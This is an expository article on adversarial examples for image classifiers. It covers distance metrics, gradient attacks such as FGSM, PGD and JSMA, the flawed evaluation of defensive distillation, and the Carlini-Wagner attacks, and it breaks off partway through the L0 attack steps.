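# Measuring the robustness of neural networks to adversarial examples: attacks, defences and failed evaluations

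## Adversarial examples and two ways to measure robustness

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier gives it a wrong label. The change is often too small for a person to notice. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) shows a photograph that a neural network labels "whale" and a barely altered copy that it labels "turtle". Researchers have proposed many defences and usually test them by attacking them. A weak attack can make a weak defence look strong. This has happened often. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) reports that the evaluations of most proposed defences soon turned out to be incorrect or incomplete.

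An image classifier takes an image x, which is a long list of pixel values (here between 0 and 1 unless stated otherwise), and returns one label from a fixed set. A neural network first computes a score for each class. These scores are the logits, Z(x). A function called the softmax then turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1,

$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j}},$$

which people read as probabilities. The label C(x) is the class with the largest probability, and therefore also the class with the largest logit.

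The loss is a number that measures how badly the network does on an image whose correct label is y. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is −log of the probability that the network gives to y, so it is near 0 for a confident correct answer and large for a confident wrong one. The gradient of the loss is a list of its slopes, one for each adjustable quantity. During training, an engineer takes the gradient with respect to the network's weights and adjusts them to lower the loss. An attacker instead takes the gradient with respect to the pixels and adjusts those to raise the loss, leaving the weights fixed.

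Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They also found that an image altered to fool one network often fools another with a different architecture or training data, a property called transfer. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) developed much the same idea in computer security in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013. They used gradients to disguise malicious PDF files as harmless ones.

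### Distances and threat models

"Slightly" needs a number. Write δ for the perturbation, the change added to the original image, so that the attacker's image is x + δ. The distortion is the size of δ, and three ways of measuring it are in common use:

- L0 is the number of pixels that differ.
- L2 is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. It can stay small when many pixels change a little.
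- L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel. A limit of ε in L∞ lets the attacker alter every pixel, each by at most ε.

No one claims that any of these distance metrics matches human perception exactly. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, used all three and declined to say which is best. Carlini and colleagues concede that real-world attackers face other limits, but they think a network that fails under these simple limits will almost certainly fail under realistic ones too.

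A claim that a network is robust needs a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may change. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong label, which is harder. Running a targeted attack for every wrong label and keeping the result closest to the original input gives an untargeted attack. A white-box attacker knows the architecture, the weights and the defence. A black-box attacker has no access to the network's internals, and either works from its outputs or trains a substitute network, attacks that, and relies on the adversarial examples transferring to the original. Even a crude substitute can work. Biggio and colleagues trained theirs on only 100 files and evaded the real classifiers almost as often as with full knowledge.

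A network that is robust to white-box attackers is also robust to black-box ones, but the reverse does not hold. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) criticises earlier papers for using "white-box", "grey-box" and "black-box" for slightly different assumptions, often giving one term several meanings. Listing exactly what the attacker has access to is therefore safer than using any of these labels.

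### What an attack can establish

There are two common ways to put a number on robustness. One is the smallest distortion that changes the label. For a single image with correct label y it is

$$d(x) = \min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that} \quad C(x+\delta) \neq y,$$

and for a whole network it is the mean or median of d(x) over the test images. The other fixes a limit ε in advance and counts. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly after an attack that may use any δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. If the attack were perfect, this would be exactly the share of images with d(x) > ε, so the two measures carry related information. A median distortion hides how many images lie very close to a boundary, while robust accuracy at one ε hides how the network behaves at every other ε.

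For a large network, it is usually impossible to compute d(x) exactly, because the search space is huge and the loss has many local peaks. Carlini and Wagner compare two ways to bound it instead. A successful attack finds a δ that changes the label, so the size of that δ is an upper bound on d(x). A certificate, which is a proof that no δ within some size changes the label, gives a lower bound. A failed attack gives neither bound, because it may have missed an adversarial example that exists. For the same reason, the robust accuracy measured with an attack is always an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a better attack can only lower it.

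Random testing can easily miss the worst case. If a system fails once in a billion trials, an example from Carlini and colleagues, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding the failure. An evaluator can estimate average accuracy by sampling a few hundred or a few thousand images, but must search for the worst case. Making that search slower does not make a network more robust. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* points out that if an attack needs one second against one defence and ten seconds against another, but finds equally small distortions in both, the two are equally robust.

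The PDF experiments already included a failed attack that made neural networks look more robust than they were. Biggio and colleagues could get malicious files past a linear classifier almost every time by adding 5 to 10 keywords, but the neural networks seemed much more robust to the same attack. They attributed this to the networks' output being nearly flat far from the decision boundary. The gradient there was close to zero, so the attack had no direction to follow and stopped after a few steps for most files. When they added a term to the attack's objective that pulled each file towards regions with many harmless files, the same networks let through significantly more malicious files.

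### A worked example

The asymmetry is easiest to see where the right answer is known. Take an image with two pixels and a classifier with two classes whose logits are linear in the pixels. Let the margin be the target's logit minus the logit of the current label. At the original image the margin is −1, so the target trails by 1, and the margin's gradient is (3, 4). After a perturbation δ = (δ₁, δ₂) the margin is therefore

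$$-1 + 3\delta_1 + 4\delta_2,$$

and the image reaches the boundary when 3δ₁ + 4δ₂ = 1. How far away that is depends on the distance:

| Distance | Smallest δ that reaches the boundary | Size |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | (0.12, 0.16) | 0.2 |
| L∞ | (1/7, 1/7) | 1/7 ≈ 0.143 |
| L0 | (0, 1/4) | one pixel, which changes by 1/4 |

In L2 the shortest route runs straight along the gradient, whose length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, and 1/5 is 0.2. In L∞ using both pixels costs no more than using one, so both move by the same amount a, and 7a = 1. If only one pixel may change, the better choice is the one with slope 4; the other would have to move by 1/3. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give the general rule for L2, L∞ and their relatives: divide the shortfall by the size of the gradient, measured in the dual norm. For L2 the dual norm is L2 again, and for L∞ it is the sum of the absolute values. (All of this lands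 exactly on the boundary. To get across, their algorithm lengthens the final perturbation by 2%.)

Now suppose an attacker changes only the first pixel, raising it by 0.3. The margin rises to −0.1 and the label stays the same, so the attack fails at an L2 distortion of 0.3, although adversarial examples exist just beyond 0.2. Raising the pixel by 0.35 does change the label. This gives an upper bound of 0.35 on the smallest adversarial distortion, which is valid but much too loose. A certificate is also easy to compute here. With an L∞ limit of 0.1, the margin can rise by at most 0.7, which is too little to change the label, so this image counts towards robust accuracy at ε = 0.1. At ε = 0.15 the margin can rise by 1.05, which is enough to change the label, so the image no longer counts.

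A two-pixel example also can't show why real images are so fragile. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) observed that if a linear score has n inputs with weights of average size m, moving each input by ε in the direction that helps the attacker shifts the score by εmn. The shift grows with n, but the L∞ distortion stays at ε. They argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave in a largely linear way, whereas people had supposed the cause was their extreme non-linearity.

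### The early gradient attacks

Real networks are nonlinear, so no single formula gives the smallest δ. The early attacks differ mainly in how much computation they use to search for it.

The attack of Szegedy and colleagues aims at the first measure, the smallest distortion. It takes its name, L-BFGS, from the general-purpose optimiser that it uses. Since the condition "the label must be t" is awkward for an optimiser, they replaced it with a penalty and minimised

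$$c\,\|\delta\|_2^2 + \text{loss}_t(x+\delta), \qquad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n,$$

where loss_t is small when the network favours the target t. A large c keeps the image close to the original, and a small c puts the weight on changing the label. The attacker solves the problem again and again for different values of c and keeps the closest adversarial example. This is slow.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues goes to the other extreme and needs one gradient:

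$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\text{loss}(x, y)\big).$$

Every pixel moves by exactly ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. (A targeted attack instead subtracts the sign of the gradient of the target's loss.) On a linear two-class model FGSM is exact, and in the example above it gives the (1/7, 1/7) direction. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a linear classifier that separated handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale digits. With ε = 0.25, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

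On curved networks, measured robustness depends a good deal on the attack. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran three attacks on one MNIST network and reported the average L2 distortion as a fraction of the image's L2 norm. The result was 1.0 for FGSM, 0.25 for L-BFGS and 0.20 for their DeepFool, which repeatedly applies the linear formula to a new linear approximation of the network. The comparison puts FGSM at a slight disadvantage, because Goodfellow's group designed it for L∞ and for speed. Still, someone using only FGSM would have overestimated this network's robustness by a factor of about five.

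Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, kept the sign step but took many small ones and recomputed the gradient each time:

$$x_{k+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\Big(x_k + \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\text{loss}(x_k, y)\big)\Big), \qquad x_0 = x.$$

The clipping puts every pixel back within ε of its original value and within the valid range. They compared the methods on all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with pixel values from 0 to 255. FGSM halved the network's accuracy at ε = 2 but barely reduced it further until ε = 32. A larger ε allows every change that a smaller one does, so such a plateau may only mean that the attack is failing to use the larger limit. That was the case here, because the iterated method fooled the network more often, with finer changes.

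Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the version that became standard, through Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Its step is

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\Big(x_k + \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\text{loss}(x_k, y)\big)\Big),$$

where Π, the projection, returns the nearest point inside the allowed region. For L∞ this is the same clipping as before. What PGD adds is the start, a random point within ε of the image, and the option of restarting from many such points and keeping the best result. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starts on each of a handful of images. The runs ended in different places but at very similar losses, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack which uses only gradients would do much better than PGD. They had tested ordinary and adversarially trained networks,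 whose gradients are informative, and there is no reason to expect the same of a defence that spoils the gradients.

### Adversarial training

An attack can also serve as a training tool. Adversarial training means training a network on adversarial examples that the trainer generates along the way, and Mądry and colleagues wrote its aim as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \text{loss}(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

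Here θ denotes the network's weights, and the expectation is an average over images and their labels. The attacker tries to solve the inner maximization, and the trainer the outer minimization. In each round, the trainer runs PGD on a batch of images with the current weights, replaces the images with their perturbed versions, and updates the weights to lower the loss on them. PGD finds only an approximate maximum, so even a low training loss does not certify that the network is robust.

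The attack used during training also has to be strong. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on a mixture of clean images and FGSM examples, which cut the error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. But when Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM examples with a large ε, the networks overfitted to the narrow set of images that FGSM produces and showed no robustness to PGD. Testing with FGSM alone can also make a network look more robust than it is. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 after testing only with FGSM. An attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image the same grey, so no classifier could tell the images apart.

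Their own estimates of one network's robust accuracy differ by about 10 percentage points depending on the attack. They trained the network with PGD on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale. It classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. All three figures are valid upper bounds on its robust accuracy, so the lowest makes the other two irrelevant.

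## Defensive distillation and the evidence first offered for it

Defensive distillation changes only the labels that a network learns from and one number in the softmax. Unlike adversarial training, which trains a network on attacks against itself, it uses no adversarial examples. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) proposed the method in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, first posted in November 2015 and presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy the following May.

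### Distillation before it was a defence

A very large network, or the average of many networks, often classifies better than a small one but needs too much computation to serve many users. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, addressed this by training a small network to imitate the large one, a strategy that Rich Caruana and his collaborators had pioneered. An ordinary label names only the correct class, while the large network's probabilities also show which mistakes are plausible. For example, a network will very rarely mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is still many times more likely to do that than to mistake it for a carrot.

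The trouble is that a well-trained network may give the wrong classes probabilities like 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹, which are too small to influence training. So Hinton and colleagues divided the logits by a number T, the temperature, before applying the softmax:

$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j/T}}.$$

The usual softmax has T = 1. A higher T makes the probabilities more even without changing their order. For example, logits of 10, 5 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.993, 0.007 and 0.00005 at T = 1, but 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 at T = 10. Probabilities used as training labels are called soft labels. A hard label assigns 1 to the correct class and 0 to the others.

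Distillation worked well for compression. On MNIST, a large network made 67 test errors. A smaller network made 146 after ordinary training, but only 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's soft labels at temperature T = 20.

### The procedure

Papernot and colleagues kept the two training runs but dropped the compression, so both networks have the same architecture:

1. Train a first network on hard labels, with the softmax at a high temperature T.
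2. Run it on every training image, still at temperature T, and record its probabilities as soft labels.
3. Train a second network on the same images with these soft labels, at the same T.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and deploy the second network.

Defensive distillation was designed to leave the architecture unchanged, reduce accuracy only slightly and avoid slowing the network down in use. It adds time only during training.

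If F is the first network and Fᵈ the second, the loss in step 3 for an image x is

$$-\sum_i F(x)_i \log F^d(x)_i.$$

With a hard label, only the correct class contributes a term to the loss, so training keeps pushing that class's probability towards 1, even when the image is ambiguous. Their example is a badly written 7 that looks like a 1. A soft label of 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1" records the resemblance. They expected a network trained on such labels to fit individual images less tightly and its output to vary more smoothly around them.

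They pointed out a gap in this reasoning themselves. The loss in step 3 is lowest when Fᵈ equals F, so perfect training would reproduce the first network. They replied that real training is only approximate and uses a finite number of images, but their case rests mostly on their experiments, in which they found that the second network did resist attack better.

### The argument from the Jacobian

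They also had a more mathematical argument. The Jacobian is the table of all the slopes ∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ, which measure how much the probability of class i changes when input number j changes. For a softmax at temperature T, each entry is

$$\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial x_j} = \frac{1}{T}\,F_i\Big(\frac{\partial Z_i}{\partial x_j} - \sum_l F_l\,\frac{\partial Z_l}{\partial x_j}\Big).$$

Papernot and colleagues concluded that, for fixed logits, a higher temperature T makes every entry of the Jacobian smaller, both because of the factor 1/T in front of the expression and because the logits are divided by T inside the exponentials. When these derivatives are small, a small perturbation barely changes the output, and a gradient-based attack has smaller gradients to follow.

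The factor 1/T shrinks the entries, but the division inside the exponentials can enlarge them. With two classes, the entry is F₁F₂/T times the difference between the slopes of the two logits. If the logits are 10 and 0, F₁F₂ is about 0.000045 at T = 1 and 0.197 at T = 10. Dividing 0.197 by 10 gives about 0.02, so the entry is more than 400 times as large as at T = 1. Raising T is sure to shrink the entries only once T is large compared with the differences between the logits.

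Step 4 is a bigger difficulty, because it sets T to 1 and so removes the factor 1/T. Papernot and colleagues knew this, but their intuition was that the second network's weights would retain the low sensitivity learned in training, and that lowering the temperature afterwards would only make the probabilities more extreme. They wrote that this fitted their experiments but needed further formal analysis. By their own formula, though, the slopes also depend on T, so they can change even if the weights stay the same.

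Papernot and his colleagues drew a third argument from learning theory. They reasoned that training on soft labels is stable, meaning that swapping one training image changes the result very little, and that a stable method which also fits its training data generalises well. They conceded that they had not proved a distilled network generalises better than an ordinary one. Even a proof would have concerned the average loss on new images from the same source, whereas an attacker looks for the nearby image with the highest loss.

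### The attack they used

To test the defence they used the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) had introduced in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*. JSMA is a targeted attack for the L0 distance: it changes few pixels, but changes each of them a lot. In every round it considers all pairs of pixels (p, q) and computes two sums for each pair,

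$$\alpha = \sum_{i\in\{p,q\}} \frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \beta = \sum_{i\in\{p,q\}}\ \sum_{j\neq t} \frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i}.$$

Here α estimates how much brightening both pixels raises the network's output for the target class t, and β estimates the combined change in its outputs for all the other classes. A pair qualifies if α is positive and β is negative, and JSMA picks the qualifying pair with the largest −αβ. It sets both pixels to full brightness, removes them from the search and recomputes the Jacobian. It stops when the network gives the target label or when it has reached the limit on how many pixels it may change.

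The attack works with pairs because very few single pixels pass both tests. Suppose one pixel has a slope of 5 for the target and 0.1 for the other classes together, and a second pixel has slopes of −0.5 and −6. Neither qualifies alone, because the first would slightly raise the other classes and the second would slightly lower the target. As a pair, their slopes sum to α = 4.5 and β = −5.9, which gives a score of 26.55.

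JSMA reached its target in 97.1% of 270,000 attempts against an undefended MNIST network, and successful attempts changed 4.02% of the pixels on average. It could change at most 112 of the 784 pixels, or 14.29%. A test with people recruited online supports this limit. They correctly named 95.3% of unaltered digits, about 90% of digits with distortions below 14.29%, and only 71% of those with larger distortions.

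JSMA can use the slopes of either the logits or the softmax probabilities. Papernot and colleagues originally used the logits, because the softmax produced extreme slopes and worse results. Against distilled networks, they used the probabilities. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) reports this in a footnote, based on what Papernot and colleagues told Carlini and Wagner. They therefore tested their defence with the version of the attack they had earlier found weaker.

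### The results

Papernot and colleagues trained one nine-layer network for MNIST, which classified 99.51% of the test images correctly, and another for CIFAR-10, which managed 80.95%. They picked 100 test images at random from each set and attacked every image towards each of its nine wrong labels, which makes 900 targets per network. JSMA could change at most 112 features in either case. (A feature is one input number, so a colour pixel has three.) They then repeated the attack on networks distilled at different temperatures:

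| Distillation temperature | JSMA success, MNIST | JSMA success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 10 | 6.78% | 47.56% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 50 | 1.45% | 6.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

At T = 100 the attack reached about 4 of the 900 targets on MNIST and 46 on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on unaltered images changed by less than 1.37 percentage points at any temperature. At T = 20 the CIFAR-10 network reached 81.39%, slightly better than the original.

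A network distilled at T = 1 also learns from soft labels, but the row for that temperature shows almost no protection on MNIST and none on CIFAR-10. The protection therefore seems to come from the high temperature. Papernot and colleagues favoured a different explanation, the information about similar classes in the labels. They had also trained an MNIST network on labels with 0.9 for the correct class and the same small number for every other class, and JSMA still succeeded 86% of the time. That experiment shows that softening the labels is not enough, but it doesn't establish that the information about similar classes provides the protection.

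Papernot and colleagues then measured the slopes on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Distillation at T = 100 reduced the number of images for which the average size of the slopes was above 0.001 from 4,763 to 172, and raised the number for which it was below 10⁻⁴⁰ from 8 to 7,908. They described these as reductions by factors of more than 10³⁰ and took them as evidence of a smoother network. But the 1/T in their argument accounts for a factor of only 100 at T = 100, and the deployed network doesn't have that factor, so nearly all of the reduction must have had some other cause.

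Their last measure was the smallest distortion, the fewest features that JSMA had changed in a test image for any of the nine targets, averaged over all test images. On MNIST it rose from 1.55% to 14.08% of the features, about nine times as many, and on CIFAR-10 from 0.39% to 2.57%.

The MNIST figure of 14.08% is about 110 of an image's 784 pixels, and JSMA stopped once it had changed 112. Almost all the attacks on this network had failed, so an average this close to the limit suggests that each failure was counted as about 112 pixels. If so, the figure mostly reflects the attack's limit, and the nearest adversarial example could have been much closer to the original image.

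### The follow-up with FGSM

JSMA changes a few pixels by a large amount, and a defence against it may not stop an attack that changes all of them a little. Papernot and colleagues had left such attacks to future work. In July 2016, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel) tested the defence against FGSM, the one-step attack, on all 10,000 MNIST test images. With ε = 0.3, FGSM succeeded 88.03% of the time against the undefended network. Its success rate fell as the distillation temperature rose, to below 1.5% at T = 100.

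This extended the evidence to L∞, but the number is almost too good. The network distilled at T = 20 already misclassified 0.95% of the unaltered test images. If Papernot and McDaniel counted every wrong label as a success, then changing every pixel by 0.3 in the direction given by FGSM added very few errors. The network may have been that robust, or its gradient may have stopped pointing in a useful direction, as happened in Biggio and colleagues' experiments with PDF files. Testing with JSMA can't show which explanation is right, because JSMA also gets its directions from the network's gradients.

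### How far the evidence went

By the summer of 2016, the two papers gave good reason to believe that JSMA with 112 features and FGSM with ε = 0.3 would rarely fool these distilled networks. The defence was also well regarded. Even Carlini and Wagner called the first analysis "very promising" and counted distillation among the few defences with "strong security guarantees".

However, neither the guarantees nor the failure of two attacks certified that the distilled network was robust. Papernot and colleagues themselves listed L-BFGS and genetic algorithms among the attacks that might still work. Two simple checks would have helped. The first was to make adversarial examples on the undistilled network and try them on the distilled one. This needs no gradient from the distilled network, and researchers had known since 2013 that adversarial examples can transfer between networks. The second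 was to let JSMA change far more than 112 features. The perturbations would no longer have counted as small, but continued failure would have suggested a problem with the attack.

The most doubtful claim concerned attackers who know about the defence. Papernot and colleagues wrote that existing attacks were approximately optimal whatever the network, that it was unclear how an attacker could exploit knowledge of the distillation, and that the defence would therefore not start an arms race. But Goodfellow's group had built FGSM for speed, and the JSMA paper describes its method as a heuristic search without backtracking. Neither attack is guaranteed to find the smallest adversarial perturbation, or even to find one when one exists. Both also predate the defence, so neither was an attempt to get around it. Carlini and Wagner made such an attempt in July 2016, the same month as the FGSM follow-up,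 and broke the defence.

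## How the Carlini–Wagner attacks work

FGSM and JSMA, the two attacks in the distillation papers, take shortcuts. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner returned to the harder problem of finding the smallest distortion that produces a chosen label. They built one attack for each of the three distances and hoped other researchers would use them to test new defences. The L2 attack comes first here because the L0 attack runs it repeatedly and the L∞ attack reuses most of its parts.

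### Replacing the constraint with a penalty

An attacker who wants the label t must solve

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_2^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad C(x+\delta)=t, \qquad x+\delta\in[0,1]^n.$$

The label either is t or it isn't, so C has no slope for an optimiser to follow. Carlini and Wagner therefore looked for a function f that is positive until the attack succeeds, zero or negative afterwards, and gradual in between. They added it to the distance with a weight c:

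$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,f(x+\delta), \qquad x+\delta\in[0,1]^n.$$

This is the L-BFGS attack's penalty objective, but with c multiplying the other term, so a larger c gives more weight to changing the label.

The two-pixel example from the first section shows how this works. The target's logit trails by 1, and the margin's gradient, (3, 4), has length 5. Moving a distance a along the gradient cuts the target's deficit to 1 − 5a. If f is the deficit, or 0 once the deficit has gone, the attack minimises

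$$a^2 + c\,\max(1-5a,\ 0).$$

Before the boundary, the slope of this expression is 2a − 5c, so the search stops at a = 2.5c. With c = 0.04 it stops at 0.1, halfway to the boundary, and the label stays the same. With c = 0.08 it reaches the boundary at 0.2, which is the exact answer. A larger c doesn't move the minimum, because f is flat beyond the boundary and going further only increases a².

### Seven candidates for f

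Carlini and Wagner compared seven choices of f. In the first version of their paper they wrote them for an untargeted attack on an image with correct label y. Let p be the lead of the correct label over its nearest rival in probability, and m its lead in logits:

$$p = F(x')_y - \max_{i\neq y}F(x')_i, \qquad m = Z(x')_y - \max_{i\neq y}Z(x')_i.$$

Five of the candidates are then

$$f_2=\max(p,0), \quad f_3=\log(1+e^{p})-\log 2, \quad f_4=\max(F(x')_y-0.5,\ 0),$$

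$$f_6=\max(m,0), \quad f_7=\log(1+e^{m})-\log 2.$$

Here f₃ and f₇ are smoothed versions of f₂ and f₆. The function f₁ is the cross-entropy loss of the correct label with its sign reversed, so that minimising f₁ makes the loss large. The function f₅ is the negative logarithm of the combined probability of all the wrong labels. (Both also contain a constant, which doesn't affect the search.)

For each candidate they attacked 1,000 random instances, trying 20 values of c with 10,000 optimisation steps each:

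| Function | Based on | Success | Mean L2 distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | cross-entropy | 100% | 2.03 |
| f₂ | lead in probability | 78% | 1.34 |
| f₃ | lead in probability, smoothed | 53% | 1.33 |
| f₄ | probability above 0.5 | 73% | 1.58 |
| f₅ | log of the wrong labels' probability | 100% | 1.11 |
| f₆ | lead in logits | 100% | 1.11 |
| f₇ | lead in logits, smoothed | 100% | 1.13 |

The ranking of the functions is more reliable than the distances. In the published version, the average L2 distortion on MNIST is 3.47 in the comparison of functions but 1.76 in the main results, and the paper does not explain the difference.

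Carlini and Wagner call cross-entropy, the usual choice in earlier attacks, the worst of the seven objective functions. It always succeeded, but the adversarial examples it found were almost twice as far from the original images as those found by the best functions, so an evaluator who used it would have overestimated the network's robustness by the same factor. The functions f₂, f₃ and f₄ failed on between 22% and 47% of the instances. A confident network gives the correct label a probability so close to 1 that a small change to the image barely affects it, so these three functions have almost no slope at the start. Their mean distortions look better than they should, because a failed attack has no distance to average and the failures were probably on the harder images.

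No single c suits a whole search with cross-entropy because the slope of f₁ changes too much along the way. With two classes, it is the slope of the logit margin multiplied by 1 − F(x')_y, the probability of the wrong label. That factor is about 0.000045 when the correct label leads by 10 logits and 0.5 at the boundary, roughly 11,000 times as large.

Suppose the correct label leads by 10 and the margin still changes by 5 for each unit of distance, so the boundary lies at a = 2. With f₆, c = 0.8 is enough, and the search stops at exactly 2. With cross-entropy (f₁), plain gradient descent stalls near the original image unless c is about 650, because the gradient of the loss is so small there that the distance penalty outweighs it. But at c = 650, the weighted gradient of the loss is about 400 times that of the penalty when the search reaches the boundary, so the search overshoots. Beyond the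 boundary, f₁ keeps falling without limit as the network becomes more certain of the wrong label. The two gradients would balance only at a = 1,625, far outside the range of valid images.

Carlini and Wagner stress the second half of this problem in the first version of their paper, where they say that cross-entropy leads gradient descent to very strong but very distant adversarial examples. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) describes both halves. The loss has no bound and grows by several orders of magnitude during the search, which makes it hard to find a good step size. The function f₅ is also the logarithm of a probability, but it avoids both faults. Its slope is the margin's slope times F(x')_y. This factor starts near 1, has only halved at the boundary and then shrinks towards 0.

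The final attack uses f₆ in a targeted form and adds a confidence parameter, κ:

$$f(x')=\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t}Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\ -\kappa\Big).$$

The inner expression measures how far the target's logit is below the largest other logit. With κ = 0, f stops falling as soon as the two are equal, so the attack returns an image that has barely crossed the boundary. With a positive κ, f keeps falling until the target's logit is larger by κ. In the two-pixel example, raising κ from 0 to 1 moves the end point from 0.2 to 0.4 and raises the smallest c that reaches it from 0.08 to 0.16. Carlini and Wagner set κ to 0 when they measure distortion and raise it when they want adversarial examples that transfer to another network. This difference between logits also depends on their scale. AutoAttack, a later standard test, uses a loss that removes this weakness.

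### Searching for c

In the two-pixel example, every c from 0.08 upwards gives the same minimum, but on a real network a large c can spoil the search because f dominates the first steps. In the example, the slope of the f term at the original image is 5c, so a step of 0.01 times the slope covers 0.004 when c = 0.08 and 5 when c = 100. The larger step is 25 times the distance to the boundary. The distance penalty would eventually bring the search back on a linear model, but on a curved one the search may by then have settled near a distant part of the boundary.

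Carlini and Wagner used f₂ to measure the effect of c at values from 0.01 to 1,000,000. The attack rarely succeeded below c = 1, worked about equally well from 1 to 100, and found adversarial examples farther from the original input above 100. Choosing the smallest c that succeeded gave a distortion within 5% of what the best c achieved in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%.

They find this c by binary search, rerunning the whole optimisation for each value. If c = 0.01 fails in the two-pixel example and c = 0.1 succeeds, the next value is the midpoint, 0.055. That fails too, because the optimisation stops at a = 0.1375. The next value, 0.0775, narrowly fails, and 0.08875 succeeds. Each run halves the interval that contains the true threshold of 0.08.

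The search must be run separately for each image. Rony and colleagues recorded the best c for MNIST images and found values from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a more than 65,000-fold range. Adversarially trained networks often needed larger values than ordinary ones. An evaluator who tunes c on an undefended network and reuses it on a defended one could therefore mistake a poor setting for robustness.

### Valid pixels, restarts and rounding

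The pixels of x + δ must stay between 0 and 1. The L-BFGS attack uses an optimiser that accepts such limits directly, but most optimisers do not. Carlini and Wagner tried three ways to enforce the limits with these other optimisers.

The first was projection, the clipping after each step that PGD also uses. It can work badly with optimisers that carry momentum from earlier steps, because clipping changes the image but not the momentum. A second method leaves the pixel variables unbounded and clips them only before passing them to f. A variable may then drift to 1.3 while f receives 1. Small changes to the variable no longer affect f, so the slope is zero and gives the search no direction, even if lowering the pixel would help.

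Their third method replaces each pixel with a new variable wᵢ:

$$x_i+\delta_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(w_i)+1\big).$$

The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so the right-hand side lies between 0 and 1 whatever wᵢ is. For example, w = 0 gives 0.5 and w = 2 gives 0.982. The optimiser can now move w freely, and every image it visits is valid. An exactly black or white pixel would need an infinite w, so in practice the search has to start slightly inside the range. With this change of variables, the complete L2 attack is

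$$\min_{w}\ \Big\|\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1)-x\Big\|_2^2 + c\,f\Big(\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1)\Big).$$

With the better loss functions, the three methods performed similarly. With f₆, the mean distortion was 1.11 for tanh, 1.16 for clipping inside f and 1.27 for projection, while with f₇ projection did about as well as tanh. Plain gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum and Adam all found equally good solutions, but Adam, which adapts the step size for each variable, needed almost ten times fewer steps.

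Gradient descent can still end in a local minimum, so Carlini and Wagner start it from several random points around the original image, no farther away than the closest adversarial example found so far. In the first version of their paper, they report that this lowered the distortion by 12% on average.

The last step is to round the pixel values, because the optimiser works with real numbers but stored images use whole numbers from 0 to 255. Earlier work had mostly ignored rounding. This was harmless for FGSM with ε = 0.1, which changes pixels by about 25 levels, but the new attacks often change them by only one or two, so rounding can undo the attack. In the two-pixel example, the best perturbation, (0.12, 0.16), is 30.6 and 40.8 levels. Rounding to 31 and 41 takes the image just over the boundary, but 30 and 40 would leave it short. When rounding weakens an attack, Carlini and Wagner repair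 it by changing one pixel value at a time. They count an attack as successful only if the rounded image still gets the target label.

### The L0 attack

The number of changed pixels has no useful slope, so gradient descent cannot minimise it directly. Carlini and Wagner use the L2 attack to find out which pixels are unnecessary:

1. Run the L2 attack with every pixel free to change.
2. For each pixel, multiply its change by the slope of f at that pixel, which estimates how much the change contributed.
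3. Return the pixel with the smallest contribution to its original value and freeze it there.
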